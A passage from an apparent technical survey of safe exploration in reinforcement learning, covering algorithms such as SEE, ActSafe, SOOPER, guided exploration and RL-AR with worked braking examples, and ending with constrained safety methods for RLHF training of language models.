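However, the test ended 31.4 m from the obstacle, and the car has never braked beyond that point. The new limit is valid only if the brakes work equally well on the whole road. If the last 20 m are wet and allow braking at only 6 m/s², a car that starts braking at 28.6 m hits the obstacle at about 6 m/s, a crash the old limit would have prevented.

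The engineer could make the weaker assumption that the available braking at each point is the same at every speed and changes by at most 0.02 m/s² per metre of road. Next to the obstacle, 31.4 m beyond the end of the test, the available braking is then at least $7 - 0.02 \times 31.4 = 6.37$ m/s². If braking decreases at the maximum rate along the untested road, the car needs 30.0 m to stop from 20 m/s.

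The car can now safely run a second test from 30.0 m. If it again achieves 7 m/s², it stops 1.4 m from the obstacle, having tested almost the whole road. The required distance then falls to 28.6 m. The weaker assumption requires one more test than the stronger one, but the engineer has to assume less. The wet road would violate the weaker assumption too, because braking there drops by 1 m/s² at a single point.

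### Safe equilibrium exploration

Yang and colleagues turned this alternation between testing and expanding into an algorithm called safe equilibrium exploration (SEE). Each round has two steps:

1. Find the *maximum feasible zone* under the current uncertain model, which is the union of all its feasible zones.
2. Collect data throughout this zone and find the *least uncertain model*, which keeps only the next states that the data and the continuity assumption still allow.

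To find the maximum feasible zone, the algorithm calculates how soon a violation could occur. Let $N$ be the number of steps until the first violation if the agent takes action $a$ in state $x$ and then acts as safely as possible, while the worst possible next state always occurs. The algorithm calculates $G(x,a) = \gamma^N$, where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a violation after two steps gives 0.81 and one after 20 steps gives 0.12. If no violation ever occurs, $G$ is 0, so the zone contains exactly the state-action pairs with $G = 0$.

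The algorithm does not have to simulate infinitely many steps, because $G$ satisfies

$$G(x,a) = c(x) + (1 - c(x))\,\gamma \max_{x' \in \hat f(x,a)}\ \min_{a'}\ G(x',a'),$$

where $c(x)$ is 1 if $x$ violates the constraint and 0 otherwise. The maximum selects the worst next state, and the minimum selects the safest action there. Yang and colleagues prove that repeatedly applying the right-hand side leads to the correct $G$ from any starting values, because each pass shrinks the largest error by at least the factor $\gamma$.

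For the second step, they assume that the environment is *Lipschitz continuous*. This means that for some constant $L$ and any two state-action pairs,

$$d\big(f(x_1,a_1),\, f(x_2,a_2)\big) \le L\, d\big((x_1,a_1),\, (x_2,a_2)\big),$$

where $d$ measures distance. Inside the zone, the agent tries every pair and replaces each set of possible next states with the one it observes. Outside the zone, it uses the Lipschitz condition to remove next states that are too far from the observed ones.

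Suppose a robot tries an action in some state and ends up at position 10. For an untested state-action pair at a distance of 1 from the tested one, the model allows next positions from 7 to 13. If $L = 2$, the next position can differ from 10 by at most 2, so only positions from 8 to 12 remain. If $L = 3$, it can differ by up to 3, so the test doesn't rule out any of the positions the model allows.

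The model never becomes more uncertain, because the algorithm only removes possible next states. The zone never shrinks either. If all possible next states of a pair were inside the zone before the update, the remaining ones still are, so the old zone is feasible under the new model and the new maximum zone contains it.

The agent reaches an *equilibrium* when neither the zone nor the model changes any further. The zone is then as large as the model allows, and more data from the zone cannot make the model less uncertain. With finitely many states and actions, this happens after a finite number of rounds.

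SEE also avoids the safety paradox that Yang and colleagues describe, because it can learn about danger without violations. Ordinary safe data reduce the number of possible next states, including dangerous ones.

The theory assumes that the agent can start an episode in any state and collect data on every state-action pair in the zone. The environment is also deterministic, so one visit to each pair is enough. A real car would have to drive to each state first, and would need repeated tests if its brakes behaved slightly differently each time.

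The equilibrium zone can be smaller than the maximum feasible zone under the true environment, because the model may still be uncertain outside the equilibrium zone. The agent may also fail to reach a safe region that is separate from its starting zone. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) describes the same limit for policies, where an agent can't expect to discover a separate group of safe policies if it would have to run possibly unsafe ones to get there. For example, a robot may be safe on either of two platforms but could fall the first time it tries to jump between them.

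### Why the agent needs a continuity assumption

Most work on safe exploration assumes some form of continuity. Yang and colleagues show why with a proof about how zones expand.

Suppose $Z$ is the maximum feasible zone under the agent's current model, and a later model allows the agent to add a set of pairs $\Delta Z$. Under the later model, every pair in $\Delta Z$ leads only to states in $Z$ or $\Delta Z$. Under the current model, at least one of these pairs could lead somewhere else, since otherwise $Z$ would not be the maximum zone. The later model must therefore have ruled out a next state for some pair *outside* $Z$.

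But the agent can collect data only inside $Z$, so it needs an assumption that connects the pairs it has tried with those it has not. Yang and colleagues conclude that the environment must have some form of continuity.

The proof shows only that there must be some connection between tested and untested cases. Lipschitz continuity can provide it, and so can a formula with an unknown constant. In the first version of the braking test, the assumption that the brakes work equally well everywhere extended the result to the untested road.

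### The NP-hard step

Finding the least uncertain model exactly is difficult. A next state remains possible if it belongs to at least one complete model of the environment that fits the data and satisfies the Lipschitz condition everywhere. The algorithm can't check this by comparing the state with one observation at a time.

Yang and colleagues represent the problem as a graph. Each node combines a state, an action and a possible next state. An edge connects two nodes if they belong to different state-action pairs and together satisfy the Lipschitz condition. A complete model is then a *clique*, a group of nodes in which every two share an edge, with one node for each state-action pair. The algorithm can remove a node exactly when it belongs to no such clique.

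Deciding whether a graph contains a clique of a given size is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm is fast on all large graphs. Yang and colleagues know of no fast method for this kind of graph either, so they use a simpler test. It removes a next state only if some other state-action pair has no possible next state compatible with it.

This test can fail to rule out next states that are compatible with every other pair separately but not with all of them at once. Keeping these next states in the model can make the zone smaller but never makes it unsafe.

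Even the simpler test is slow. With $N$ state-action pairs and at most $M$ possible next states for each, its running time grows at most in proportion to $N^3M^3$. A finer resolution increases $N$, and doubling $N$ multiplies the bound by eight. Yang and colleagues suggest neural networks for larger problems, but a network could wrongly exclude the true next state, so the guarantee would no longer hold automatically.

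### Results on three control tasks

Yang and colleagues tested SEE on three simulated systems: a double integrator, in which the agent controls the acceleration of a point on a line; a pendulum; and a unicycle that moves at constant speed and has to steer around an obstacle. All three tasks have a finite number of states and actions.

The table shows how much of the true maximum feasible zone the agent found. The default value of $L$ is 1.73 for the double integrator, which is its true constant, and 3 for the pendulum.

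| Task and setting | Rounds | Share of maximum zone found |
|---|---|---|
| Double integrator, default | 8 | 100% |
| Double integrator, $L = 1.90$ | 10 | 100% |
| Double integrator, $L = 2.00$ | 2 | 1.08% |
| Double integrator, much smaller region known in advance | 1 | 0.04% |
| Pendulum, default | 14 | 52.05% |
| Pendulum, larger region known in advance | 7 | 62.71% |
| Pendulum, more uncertain initial model | 6 | 10.10% |
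| Pendulum, $L = 4$ | 1 | 8.55% |
| Unicycle | 10 | 95.78% |

The results depend heavily on prior knowledge. On the double integrator, the agent found the whole zone when $L$ was 10% too high but only about 1% of it when $L$ was 16% too high. With the larger value, each observation ruled out too few next states for the zone to keep growing. The initial error bound mattered much less on this task. The agent found the whole zone in 11 rounds even when the initial sets had five times the default radius.

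The double integrator also shows that a model does not have to be accurate everywhere. At the end of the default run, the model had no unnecessary next states inside the maximum feasible zone but an average of 5.6 per pair outside it. The agent did not need precise predictions outside the zone because it would never go there.

On the pendulum, the agent found only about half the zone. Either it could not safely explore the rest under these assumptions, or the simplified test kept too many possible next states. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

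Yang and colleagues report no constraint violations on any task. The theory predicts this, because they built each initial model by drawing a ball around the true next state. In the first two tasks, they also gave the agent the exact model near the balance point. On a real system, the engineer would have to build the initial model without knowing the true next state, for example from plausible ranges for mass and friction or from earlier recordings.

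### When the prior knowledge is wrong

An incorrect assumption can reduce the return, make the system unsafe or have no effect, depending on the direction of the error. Suppose an engineer believes that a car's maximum braking is between 6 and 7 m/s², but it is really 8. The model is not well-calibrated, but the car stays safe because it can stop sooner than predicted. Yang and colleagues note that safety only requires the model's worst case to be at least as dangerous as what really happens. If the maximum is really 5 m/s², the car may enter a state from which it can't stop in time.

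An incorrect Lipschitz constant has similar effects. If $L$ is too high, the agent explores less than it could. If $L$ is too low, the algorithm may rule out the true next state and add unsafe pairs to the zone. More rounds can make this worse, because the agent collects data in each new zone as if it were safe.

Yang and colleagues advise engineers to start with a high value of $L$ and lower it until they get a useful zone, without going below the true value. This advice is hard to follow when nobody knows the true value. In the double integrator tests, reducing $L$ from 2.00 to 1.90 suddenly opened up the whole zone, but an engineer could see the same sudden growth after lowering $L$ below its true value.

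Engineers can estimate the Lipschitz constant from recorded data. One method compares many pairs of transitions and takes the largest ratio of the difference in next state to the difference in state and action. It repeats this for several samples, then fits a probability distribution to the largest ratios to estimate their upper limit. The result is a statistical estimate, so it can be too low, especially if the data don't cover some conditions, such as a wet patch of road.

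An unsuitable initial policy may affect the return but not safety. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) considers a cautious initial policy that incurs more cost than the best policy. The algorithm may never reach the best policy, but it still converges to the best one it can reach safely from its starting point.

### Feasible policy iteration

SEE finds a safe zone and a model, but it doesn't choose a policy that earns a high return. Feasible policy iteration, which follows the actor-critic-scenery scheme, chooses such a policy when the model is known.

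Yang and colleagues prove that an update never shrinks the policy's feasible region. Outside the region, the new policy picks actions that delay a violation as much as possible, assuming the agent follows the old policy afterwards. For example, if the agent would crash after 20 steps under the old policy, and a different first action would delay the crash to step 25, the new policy takes that action. It chooses the same way in each later state, which can delay the crash further but can't bring it forward. If these choices prevent the crash altogether, the starting state joins the region.

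Inside the old region, the new policy may choose only actions that keep the agent there, so that region is still safe. The proof also shows that the return from each state in it never falls.

This guarantee is stronger than a Lagrange multiplier's. An agent that starts in the first policy's safe region stays safe under every later policy. For example, if the first policy needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s, a later one may brake harder and make 30 m also safe, but 50 m will remain safe.

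The algorithm always has an acceptable update because the current policy already keeps the agent inside its own region. It therefore needs no recovery step, unlike constrained policy optimization.

The proof assumes a deterministic environment with finitely many states and actions, and the updates use the exact model. An engineer could in principle run the algorithm inside a zone found by SEE. The model is exact there because the agent has tried every state-action pair in the zone. No permitted action leads out of it.

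In larger problems, neural networks have to estimate the region. Yang and colleagues report no violations on low-dimensional tasks, but on high-dimensional tasks they claim only better constraint satisfaction and higher reward than existing methods.

### Gaussian-process methods

Before SEE, many methods for safe exploration used Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that give a prediction $\mu$ and its uncertainty $\sigma$. The uncertainty is small near observed data and grows with distance from it. This gives the agent both an error bound and a form of continuity.

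The agent can treat every value between $\mu - \beta\sigma$ and $\mu + \beta\sigma$ as possible, where $\beta$ sets the level of caution. Suppose the model predicts braking of 7 m/s² with $\sigma = 0.5$, and the engineer chooses $\beta = 2$. The lowest braking in this range is 6 m/s², so the car must allow 33.3 m to stop from 20 m/s. If more data reduce $\sigma$ to 0.25, the lowest braking rises to 6.5 m/s² and the stopping distance falls to 30.8 m.

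In 2017, Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues combined a Gaussian process model with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls as a system settles. If the model predicts with high confidence that this quantity will fall from every state in a region, the agent can treat the region as safe. It collects data there, improves the model and the policy, and gradually expands the region.

According to Yang and colleagues, such methods can explore larger zones than safeguards with hand-designed constraints, but it was unclear whether they could reach the maximum zone. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) also points out that the 2017 method needs a simulator that can generate transitions, so it does not suit ordinary online learning.

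Other researchers use a Gaussian process without modelling the dynamics. *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints* directly tunes the parameters of a control algorithm. Methods of this type start with parameters known to be safe and try similar ones that the Gaussian process predicts are also safe. They have worked well on real hardware but are hard to scale beyond controllers with a few parameters.

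### ActSafe

ActSafe extends this approach to larger policies by learning a model of the dynamics. It enforces a cost limit rather than a state-wise constraint. The theory assumes that the engineer knows at least one policy within the limit. It also assumes Gaussian noise and dynamics smooth enough for a Gaussian process to describe with reliable error bounds.

The algorithm keeps a set of policies that it treats as safe. To check a new policy, it takes the highest plausible cost of a policy already in the set and adds a bound on how much the two policies' costs can differ. The new policy joins the set only if this total is within the limit.

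Suppose the cost limit is 10 and the known policy's cost could plausibly be as high as 6. A new policy whose cost can differ from the known policy's by at most 3 is acceptable, because $6 + 3 = 9$, but one whose cost can differ by 5 is not, because $6 + 5 = 11$. If more data reduce the known policy's highest plausible cost to 4, the second policy also becomes acceptable, because $4 + 5 = 9$. The agent can therefore expand its choice of policies by learning more about those it already considers safe.

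ActSafe first spends a fixed number of episodes on this expansion. During these episodes, it ignores the task's reward and runs the safe policies that should provide the most information about the dynamics. It then uses the model to look for a policy with a high return. An agent that pursued reward from the start might never gather the data needed to show that the best policy is safe.

In the practical version, the second stage is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about safety:

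$$\max_{\pi}\ \max_{f \in \mathcal{Q}_n} J(\pi,f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{f' \in \mathcal{Q}_n} J_C(\pi,f') \le d,$$

where $\mathcal{Q}_n$ is the set of plausible models after $n$ episodes. Suppose the cost limit is 7. One policy has plausible returns from 6 to 9 and plausible costs from 3 to 8. Another has returns from 4 to 8 and costs from 2 to 6. The agent rejects the first because it might cost 8, and runs the second in the hope that its return is 8. If the hope is wrong, the agent loses some reward but learns more about the dynamics.

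As and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability, every policy the idealised algorithm runs stays within the cost limit. After enough episodes, it also finds a policy whose return is close to the best among those it can reach through a given number of expansions. For this result, the algorithm chooses the final policy by its lowest plausible return instead of its highest.

The bound on the number of episodes is very large. It grows at least as fast as the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by at least about 64. The number of episodes actually needed may be much smaller.

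As and colleagues tested a version of ActSafe that uses Gaussian processes on a simulated pendulum and a cart that balances a pole. It incurred no safety cost in ten episodes of exploration. A version that used only the average prediction was unsafe, and so was a different exploration method, which ignored safety. ActSafe's final return was lower than theirs, which As and colleagues attribute to its caution.

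ActSafe was also tested in Safety Gym with camera images. Gaussian processes are difficult to use with such large inputs, so this version used several neural networks instead and treated disagreement between them as uncertainty. It had much lower costs than the other methods and a slightly lower return than the best of them. In three harder tasks with no intermediate rewards, ActSafe collected far more reward than a version that pursued only reward, and exceeded the cost limit once.

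In these tests, the agent first collected 200,000 steps of data without any penalty for unsafe behaviour, because networks with random parameters can't predict danger. These steps were less than 5% of the total, and As and colleagues compare them to data that engineers might collect under supervision. They also ran experiments in which the agent calibrated its model in a simulator and then had to explore safely under different dynamics.

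## Training in simulation first, then safely on the real system

An engineer can train the same agent in both modes, first by OTOI in a simulator or laboratory, where violations do little harm, and then by SOTI on the real system, where every interaction has to be safe. The first phase provides the prior knowledge that safe exploration requires.

This knowledge can be a policy, a safety critic or a safe set. A policy gives the agent an action to fall back on in each state. A safety critic estimates the future safety cost of an action, so the agent can also use it to check actions that another policy proposes. A safe set allows any action that keeps the system inside it, but the agent needs a model to predict which state each action leads to.

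A mismatch between simulator and reality can make the policy, the safety critic and the safe set wrong at once. Suppose a simulated car brakes at 8 m/s², but the real one brakes at only 6 m/s². In the simulator, the policy learns to brake fully from 20 m/s when an obstacle is 26 m away, and it stops with a metre to spare. The real car hits the obstacle at more than 9 m/s. A safety critic trained in the same simulator would have predicted no collision, and the safe set would have included the starting state. More training in the simulator doesn't help, because it only makes the policy, critic and set more accurate for the simulated brakes.

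The engineer can instead train the policy for every braking rate from 6 to 8 m/s², so that it brakes early enough for the weakest brakes in this range. The agent can then use real data to recover some of the return it lost by being cautious.

### A guide that takes over after an unsafe step

In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023), Yang, Simão and colleagues assume that the engineer doesn't yet know the real task during the first phase. For example, a robot can learn in a laboratory to avoid hazards before anyone decides where it should go.

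They train two policies. The *guide* learns in the controlled environment, where it observes safety costs but no task reward. It must keep its expected cost within a limit, and it receives an artificial reward for the distance it moves at each step, which makes it explore more of the space. The *student* learns the real task later.

In each episode on the real task, the student acts first. After the first step with a safety cost, the guide takes control for the rest of the episode. The student's reward also depends on how likely the guide would be to choose the same action:

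$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \lambda \log \pi_{\text{guide}}(a \mid s),$$

where $\lambda$ is the student's Lagrange multiplier. Suppose the guide would choose one action with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.01. With $\lambda = 1$, the student gets 3.9 more for the first action, but with $\lambda = 0.1$ it gets only 0.39 more. The multiplier falls as the student becomes safer, so the student gradually stops imitating the guide.

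Yang, Simão and colleagues prove that the guide stays within the cost limit on the real task under three conditions. Both phases must allow the same actions, the limit in the first phase must be no higher than the real one, and anything the guide can't observe must not affect future safety costs. The position of a goal usually meets the last condition, but a floor more slippery than the laboratory's does not. The theorem also covers only the guide acting alone, whereas in training the guide has to continue from wherever the student's unsafe step left the robot.

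They tested the method on three simulated navigation tasks in Safety Gym, with ten random seeds. The limits were 5, 8 and 25 unsafe steps per episode of up to 1,000 steps. The student and guide together stayed within the limit throughout training on all three tasks, and the student's final policy was safe without the guide. Only one other method stayed within the limits throughout training. It used an expert that could already do the real task, and the policy it trained was not safe without that expert.

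Pretraining a single policy on the guide's artificial reward did not make it safer when it learned the new task, whether it was trained with CPO or a Lagrangian version of SAC. Yang, Simão and colleagues suggest that a pretrained policy has difficulty adapting to a new reward.

Which policy collected the data also mattered. In a separate test on the simplest task, the student exceeded the limit early in training when it collected all the data. When the guide collected all the data, training was safe, but the student failed to learn the best safe policy. A fixed schedule that gradually replaced the guide with the student failed to keep training safe on the two harder tasks.

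This method cannot enforce a state-wise constraint because the guide takes over only after an unsafe step. It may suit a robot that can leave a hazard zone unharmed, but if the unsafe step is a car collision, the guide takes over too late to prevent the first one.

### A prior policy that takes over earlier

SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, returns control to a cautious *prior policy* before the agent is likely to exceed its cost limit. The prior policy comes from a simulator or from recorded data. If it comes from a simulator, the engineer must state how far the simulator's predictions may be from reality, and the policy must meet the cost limit under every model within that range, like the car policy trained for all braking rates from 6 to 8 m/s².

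At each step, the learner proposes an action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The agent carries it out only if

$$\sum_{k=0}^{t-1} \gamma^k c_k + \gamma^t Q_c(s_t,a_t) < d,$$

where $c_k$ is the safety cost at step $k$ and $d$ is the cost limit. The safety critic $Q_c$ gives a cautious estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the prior policy. If the proposal fails the test, the prior policy chooses the action.

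Suppose the limit on total cost is 10, the agent has already incurred a cost of 3, and there is no discounting. If the critic estimates a further cost of 5 for the learner's action, the total is 8, so the agent takes that action. If the estimate is 8, the total is 11, so the prior policy acts instead. Once better data reduce the second estimate from 8 to 6, the total falls to 9 and the agent can take that action too.

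The test works because, after each accepted action, the prior policy can still finish the episode within the cost limit on average. The learner can also use the part of the limit that the prior policy would not. If the limit is 10 and the prior policy has an expected cost of 4, the learner has up to 6 for actions that the prior policy would avoid.

Finding the most dangerous plausible model would take too much computation, so SOOPER uses the average prediction and increases each step's cost by a penalty proportional to the model's uncertainty. The proof can require a very large penalty. With $\gamma = 0.99$, costs of up to 1 per step, four state variables, a confidence factor of 2 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the penalty is at least 5,940 times the uncertainty. An uncertainty of 0.001 would then add almost 6 to the cost of each step, so the prior policy would stay in control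 until the model was extremely accurate.

The learner practises in the learned model, where it can try unsafe actions. A practice episode ends when the prior policy would take over, and the learner then receives the lowest plausible return the prior policy could earn from that state. If this return is 40 and the learner finds a permitted route worth 60, it learns to avoid the takeover. If its best alternative is worth 30, it does better to let the prior policy take over.

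The learner also gets a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain, so it can explore while it works on the task. ActSafe instead spends its first episodes only exploring.

The researchers prove that, with a chosen probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. They also bound the total return that the agent loses during training. If $J^*$ is the return of the best safe policy and $J_n$ is the return in episode $n$, then

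$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}(J^* - J_n) \le \mathcal{O}\left(\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}\right),$$

where $\Gamma$ measures how much the data could reveal about the dynamics. If $\Gamma$ stayed constant, four times as many episodes would double the bound on the total loss, so the bound on the average loss per episode would halve. But $\Gamma$ can grow with more data. If it grows faster than $N^{1/7}$, the bound grows faster than the number of episodes and no longer shows that the agent improves.

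Both results assume Gaussian noise, sufficiently smooth dynamics and uncertainty ranges that contain the true values. In every state, the prior policy's expected future cost must also be no higher than the best policy's.

The practical version of SOOPER uses several neural networks to estimate uncertainty, so the proofs do not fully cover it. The researchers tested it on five simulated tasks, after training each prior policy under dynamics that differed from those in the test. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training on all five tasks, and it improved on the prior policy at least as much as every other method that stayed within the limit. The reported costs were usually averages over 128 episodes, so individual episodes could still exceed the limit.

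The researchers then trained SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car operating at 60 Hz. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them, despite delays in the controls and motion-capture measurements. The prior policy came from a physics-based simulator. Over five training runs, the average cost stayed within the limit throughout, and the final reward was about twice that of the prior policy.

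This is stronger evidence for transfer than the simulated tests provide, because the researchers did not choose the errors in the simulator. But the car was small, and each run consisted of separate episodes. The researchers list constraints on particular states and learning without resets as open problems, and a full-size car on a public road would need both.

### A safe set around a chemical reactor

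Bo, Agyeman and colleagues (2023), in *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning*, carry over a safe set as well as a policy. Their simulated reactor must stay between 345 and 355 K, and the policy controls only the coolant temperature. They first calculate the reactor's maximum control invariant set, which is its feasible region.

In the first phase, PPO trained the policy for 10,000 episodes of 200 steps each. Every episode began inside the set. The reward was 10,000 for each step that ended inside the set and -1,000 for each step that ended outside it. After an exit, the simulator returned the reactor to its previous state so that the policy could act again from there.

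The table compares this training with a version that used only the limits on temperature and concentration. A failure is a test episode, run without a safeguard, in which the reactor leaves the set.

| Training episodes | Failures, trained with the set | Failures, trained without the set |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8.42% | 34.30% |
| 30,000 | 6.55% | 19.83% |
| 50,000 | 4.84% | 14.58% |

Knowing the set greatly reduced the training needed but did not make the policy reliable, so Bo and colleagues added a supervisor for the second phase. It predicts the next state, and if the reactor would leave the set, the policy trains on the predicted failure and proposes another action. After a fixed number of unsafe proposals, the supervisor takes a safe action from a backup table.

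The reactor stayed inside the set in all 10,000 episodes of this phase. Bo and colleagues then compared the policies from before and after this phase on the same 10,000 test episodes, both without the supervisor. The number of failures fell from 791 to 2.

This large improvement comes from only one of 20 training runs, so it doesn't show how much the other policies would have improved. Bo and colleagues chose that run because its failure rate was close to the average, but the rates after the first phase ranged from 0.02% to 13.90%. The safest policy was therefore already as safe as the retrained one without any supervised training.

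The comparison also doesn't separate the supervisor's effect from that of additional training. In the table, the average failure rate was still 4.84% after training for five times as many episodes in the first phase. This is indirect evidence, but more training in simulation alone would probably not have reached 0.02% in a typical run.

The result also provides little evidence about transfer to a real reactor. The system in the second phase followed the same equations as the simulator, so the supervisor's predictions were exact.

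In another experiment, Bo and colleagues added random disturbances within known bounds. They calculated a smaller safe set and made the supervisor check each action against the worst possible disturbance. The reactor again stayed inside the set in all 10,000 episodes. When the supervisor did not account for the disturbances, the reactor left the set in 28 episodes, even though the predicted states were safe.

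Each check against the worst disturbance took about 0.2 seconds, and a policy update took about 2 seconds. The reactor needed a new action only every 6 seconds, which left time for two updates. A single check would take too long for a car that needs a new action every 0.1 seconds.

### Blending a safety policy with a learner

The method in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, RL-AR, blends the actions of a model-based safety policy and a model-free learner. The safety policy's model is only an estimate. For example, a doctor may have data on how other patients responded to insulin, but a new patient may respond differently. The executed action is a weighted average of the two proposals:

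$$a = w(s)\,a_{\text{safe}} + (1-w(s))\,a_{\text{learner}}.$$

RL-AR starts with the weight $w(s)$ close to 1 and adjusts it to maximise the critic's estimate of the return. Rarely visited states have little influence on these updates, so the safety policy usually keeps most of the control in those states.

A weighted average of two proposed actions can be unsafe even when one of them is safe. Suppose a car at 20 m/s is 33.3 m from an obstacle and must brake at 6 m/s² to stop in time. If the safety policy proposes that braking with a weight of 0.9 and the learner proposes to cruise, the car brakes at 5.4 m/s² and hits the obstacle at about 6 m/s. The researchers' theorem limits how far the blended policy's return can differ from the safety policy's, but it does not limit violations.

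They tested RL-AR on four simulated systems whose parameters differed from those of the estimated model. The table gives the number of failed episodes among the first 100 training episodes, averaged over five runs. None of the learners in the table had been trained on the estimated model beforehand.

| Method | Blood glucose, insulin | Blood glucose, two hormones | Chemical reactor | Pole on a cart |
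|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-AR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety policy alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SAC | 19.0 | 59.4 | 99.2 | 93.6 |
| CPO | 8.0 | 72.4 | 100.0 | 21.8 |

The safety policy alone never failed, despite the errors in its model. RL-AR's contribution was to raise the return without losing this safety. After training, it achieved a higher return than the safety policy, outperformed SAC on three of the tasks, and roughly matched SAC on the cart.

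The researchers also trained SAC, CPO and the safety editor of Yu and colleagues on the estimated model first. This reduced their failures on the actual systems, but eliminated them only for the safety editor on the simpler glucose task. As with the guide and student, a policy trained in the first phase still needed protection in the second.

The researchers state that RL-AR kept training safe with parameter mismatches of more than 60%, but that figure applies only to the largest mismatches. In the simpler glucose task, two parameters were about 65% and 67% below their estimates, a third was 29% below, and the rest matched.

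Further tests on this task show why a single percentage is a poor guide to safety. The researchers varied two parameters and found failures only when both were at least 62.5% below their estimates. In the main test, one was 65% below its estimate and the other 29% below, and no episode failed. The direction of the error also matters, because lower values of these parameters make failure more likely.

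The safety policy caused all the failures in these tests because it relied on an inaccurate model. The learner eventually adapted enough to correct the safety policy's actions, but only after failures that could have seriously harmed a real patient.

### Data in each phase

The same number of steps can take very different amounts of time on different systems. Bo and colleagues used 2 million simulated steps in their first phase, and in one simulated test of SOOPER, the prior policy came from 2 million recorded transitions. Two million steps would take 139 days on a real reactor at one action every 6 seconds, but a little over nine hours on the race car at 60 steps per second.

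The second phase of the reactor study, like the first, ran for 10,000 episodes of 200 steps. It would take another 139 days on a real reactor, although the plant could keep producing during that time. The low final failure rate therefore came after a long period of supervised operation.

RL-AR needs much less preparation because its learner doesn't have to train in a simulator. The estimated glucose models came from measurements of real patients. The safety of the first episodes depends almost entirely on the estimated model, since the learner has had no time to correct it.

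Yang, Simão and colleagues leave the guide's training out of their counts because one guide can serve many tasks. If a guide needs 1 million steps and each student needs 200,000, one task takes 1.2 million steps, but ten tasks average 300,000 each. A guide that learns on a physical robot in a laboratory also commits real violations, and an engineer should add them to the students'.

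## The two modes in language-model training

A language model can also be a policy. The state is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next piece of text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and an algorithm such as PPO trains the language model to produce responses with a high predicted reward.

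Developers usually aim for safety only at the end of language-model training. A harmful answer does little damage in a training log, so developers can let the model produce it and then give it a bad score. But if the model can run code or reach a network during training, its output can affect other people's computers.

### Safe RLHF

In ordinary RLHF, people give one overall preference between responses. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked for two, because the more helpful answer to a dangerous question is often the more harmful one. Crowdworkers checked each response against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe or unsafe. They then ranked the responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

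A reward model was trained on the helpfulness rankings. A cost model was trained on the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels to give harmful responses a cost above zero and harmless ones a cost below zero.

The researchers first required a cost of at most zero for every response. They considered this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

$$\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0,$$

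where $C(x,y)$ is the cost of response $y$ to prompt $x$. A larger $d$ makes the limit stricter. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit.

Because costs can be negative, harmless responses can offset harmful ones. If nine responses each have a cost of −1 and a tenth has a cost of 8, the average is −0.1, which meets the limit with $d = 0$. With $d = 0.5$, the same average exceeds the limit.

Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. From the second round on, they tried to provoke harmful answers and added the successful prompts to the training data. The share of harmful responses on their evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human evaluators rated the final model more helpful. The researchers also tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, but none balanced the two goals as well as the adjustable multiplier.

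The final model still gave harmful answers to 2.45% of one set of prompts, or about one in 41. This figure doesn't cover the models that ran during training. Their answers could also do harm, because crowdworkers had to read and label many of them. Dai and colleagues organised regular meetings to reduce the workers' stress.

### Later versions of Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that also take images, and still alternates between updating the model and updating the multipliers. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead.

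Other successors change the constraint or the way the model learns, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several. HC-RLHF, by Chittepu and colleagues (2025), replaces the limit on average cost with a safety guarantee that holds with high probability. Their later method, RAD, constrains the whole distribution of costs, so a good average is less likely to mask a few very harmful answers. SafeDPO, by Kim and colleagues, solves the constrained problem with supervised learning. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the model's parameters unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates text.

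A stronger constraint on the finished model does not by itself make the intermediate models safe. In a 2026 experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, 43.5% of the updates made by a primal-dual method called ZPGPD-HF left the model over its safety limit.

### A proof that covers every model in training

That experiment comes from *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026). They require every policy that runs during training to meet the safety limits. They argue that an intermediate model's safety can matter too, because people may evaluate, inspect or even deploy it.

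Their definition also covers the slightly altered models that some algorithms run to find which way to change the parameters. Otherwise, an algorithm could keep every updated model within the limits and still collect its data with altered models that are unsafe.

The limits apply to expected values, as in constrained policy optimization. Each kind of harmlessness has a score, and the *margin* $m_i$ is the amount by which the model's expected score exceeds the required minimum. The algorithm, ZO-LBPG, maximises

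$$V_r + \eta \sum_i \log m_i,$$

where $V_r$ is expected helpfulness and $\eta$ is a small positive number. The second term is a logarithmic barrier. In the gradient, each margin's slope has weight $\eta/m_i$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the weight is 0.2 at a margin of 0.5 and 2 at a margin of 0.05, so the update moves away from a limit more strongly as the model gets closer to it.

The algorithm has to estimate all this from yes-or-no judgements. Each update has three steps:

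1. The current model answers a sample of prompts, and evaluators judge whether each answer is harmless enough. The algorithm converts the share of positive judgements into an estimated margin and subtracts an allowance for error.
2. The algorithm alters the parameters slightly in many random directions. Each altered model answers a prompt with the same random seed as the current model, so the two answers differ only if the alteration changed a choice of words. Evaluators judge which answer is more helpful and which is more harmless.
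3. The algorithm estimates the gradient from these comparisons and limits the size of the update so that no margin can shrink by more than half of its cautious estimate.

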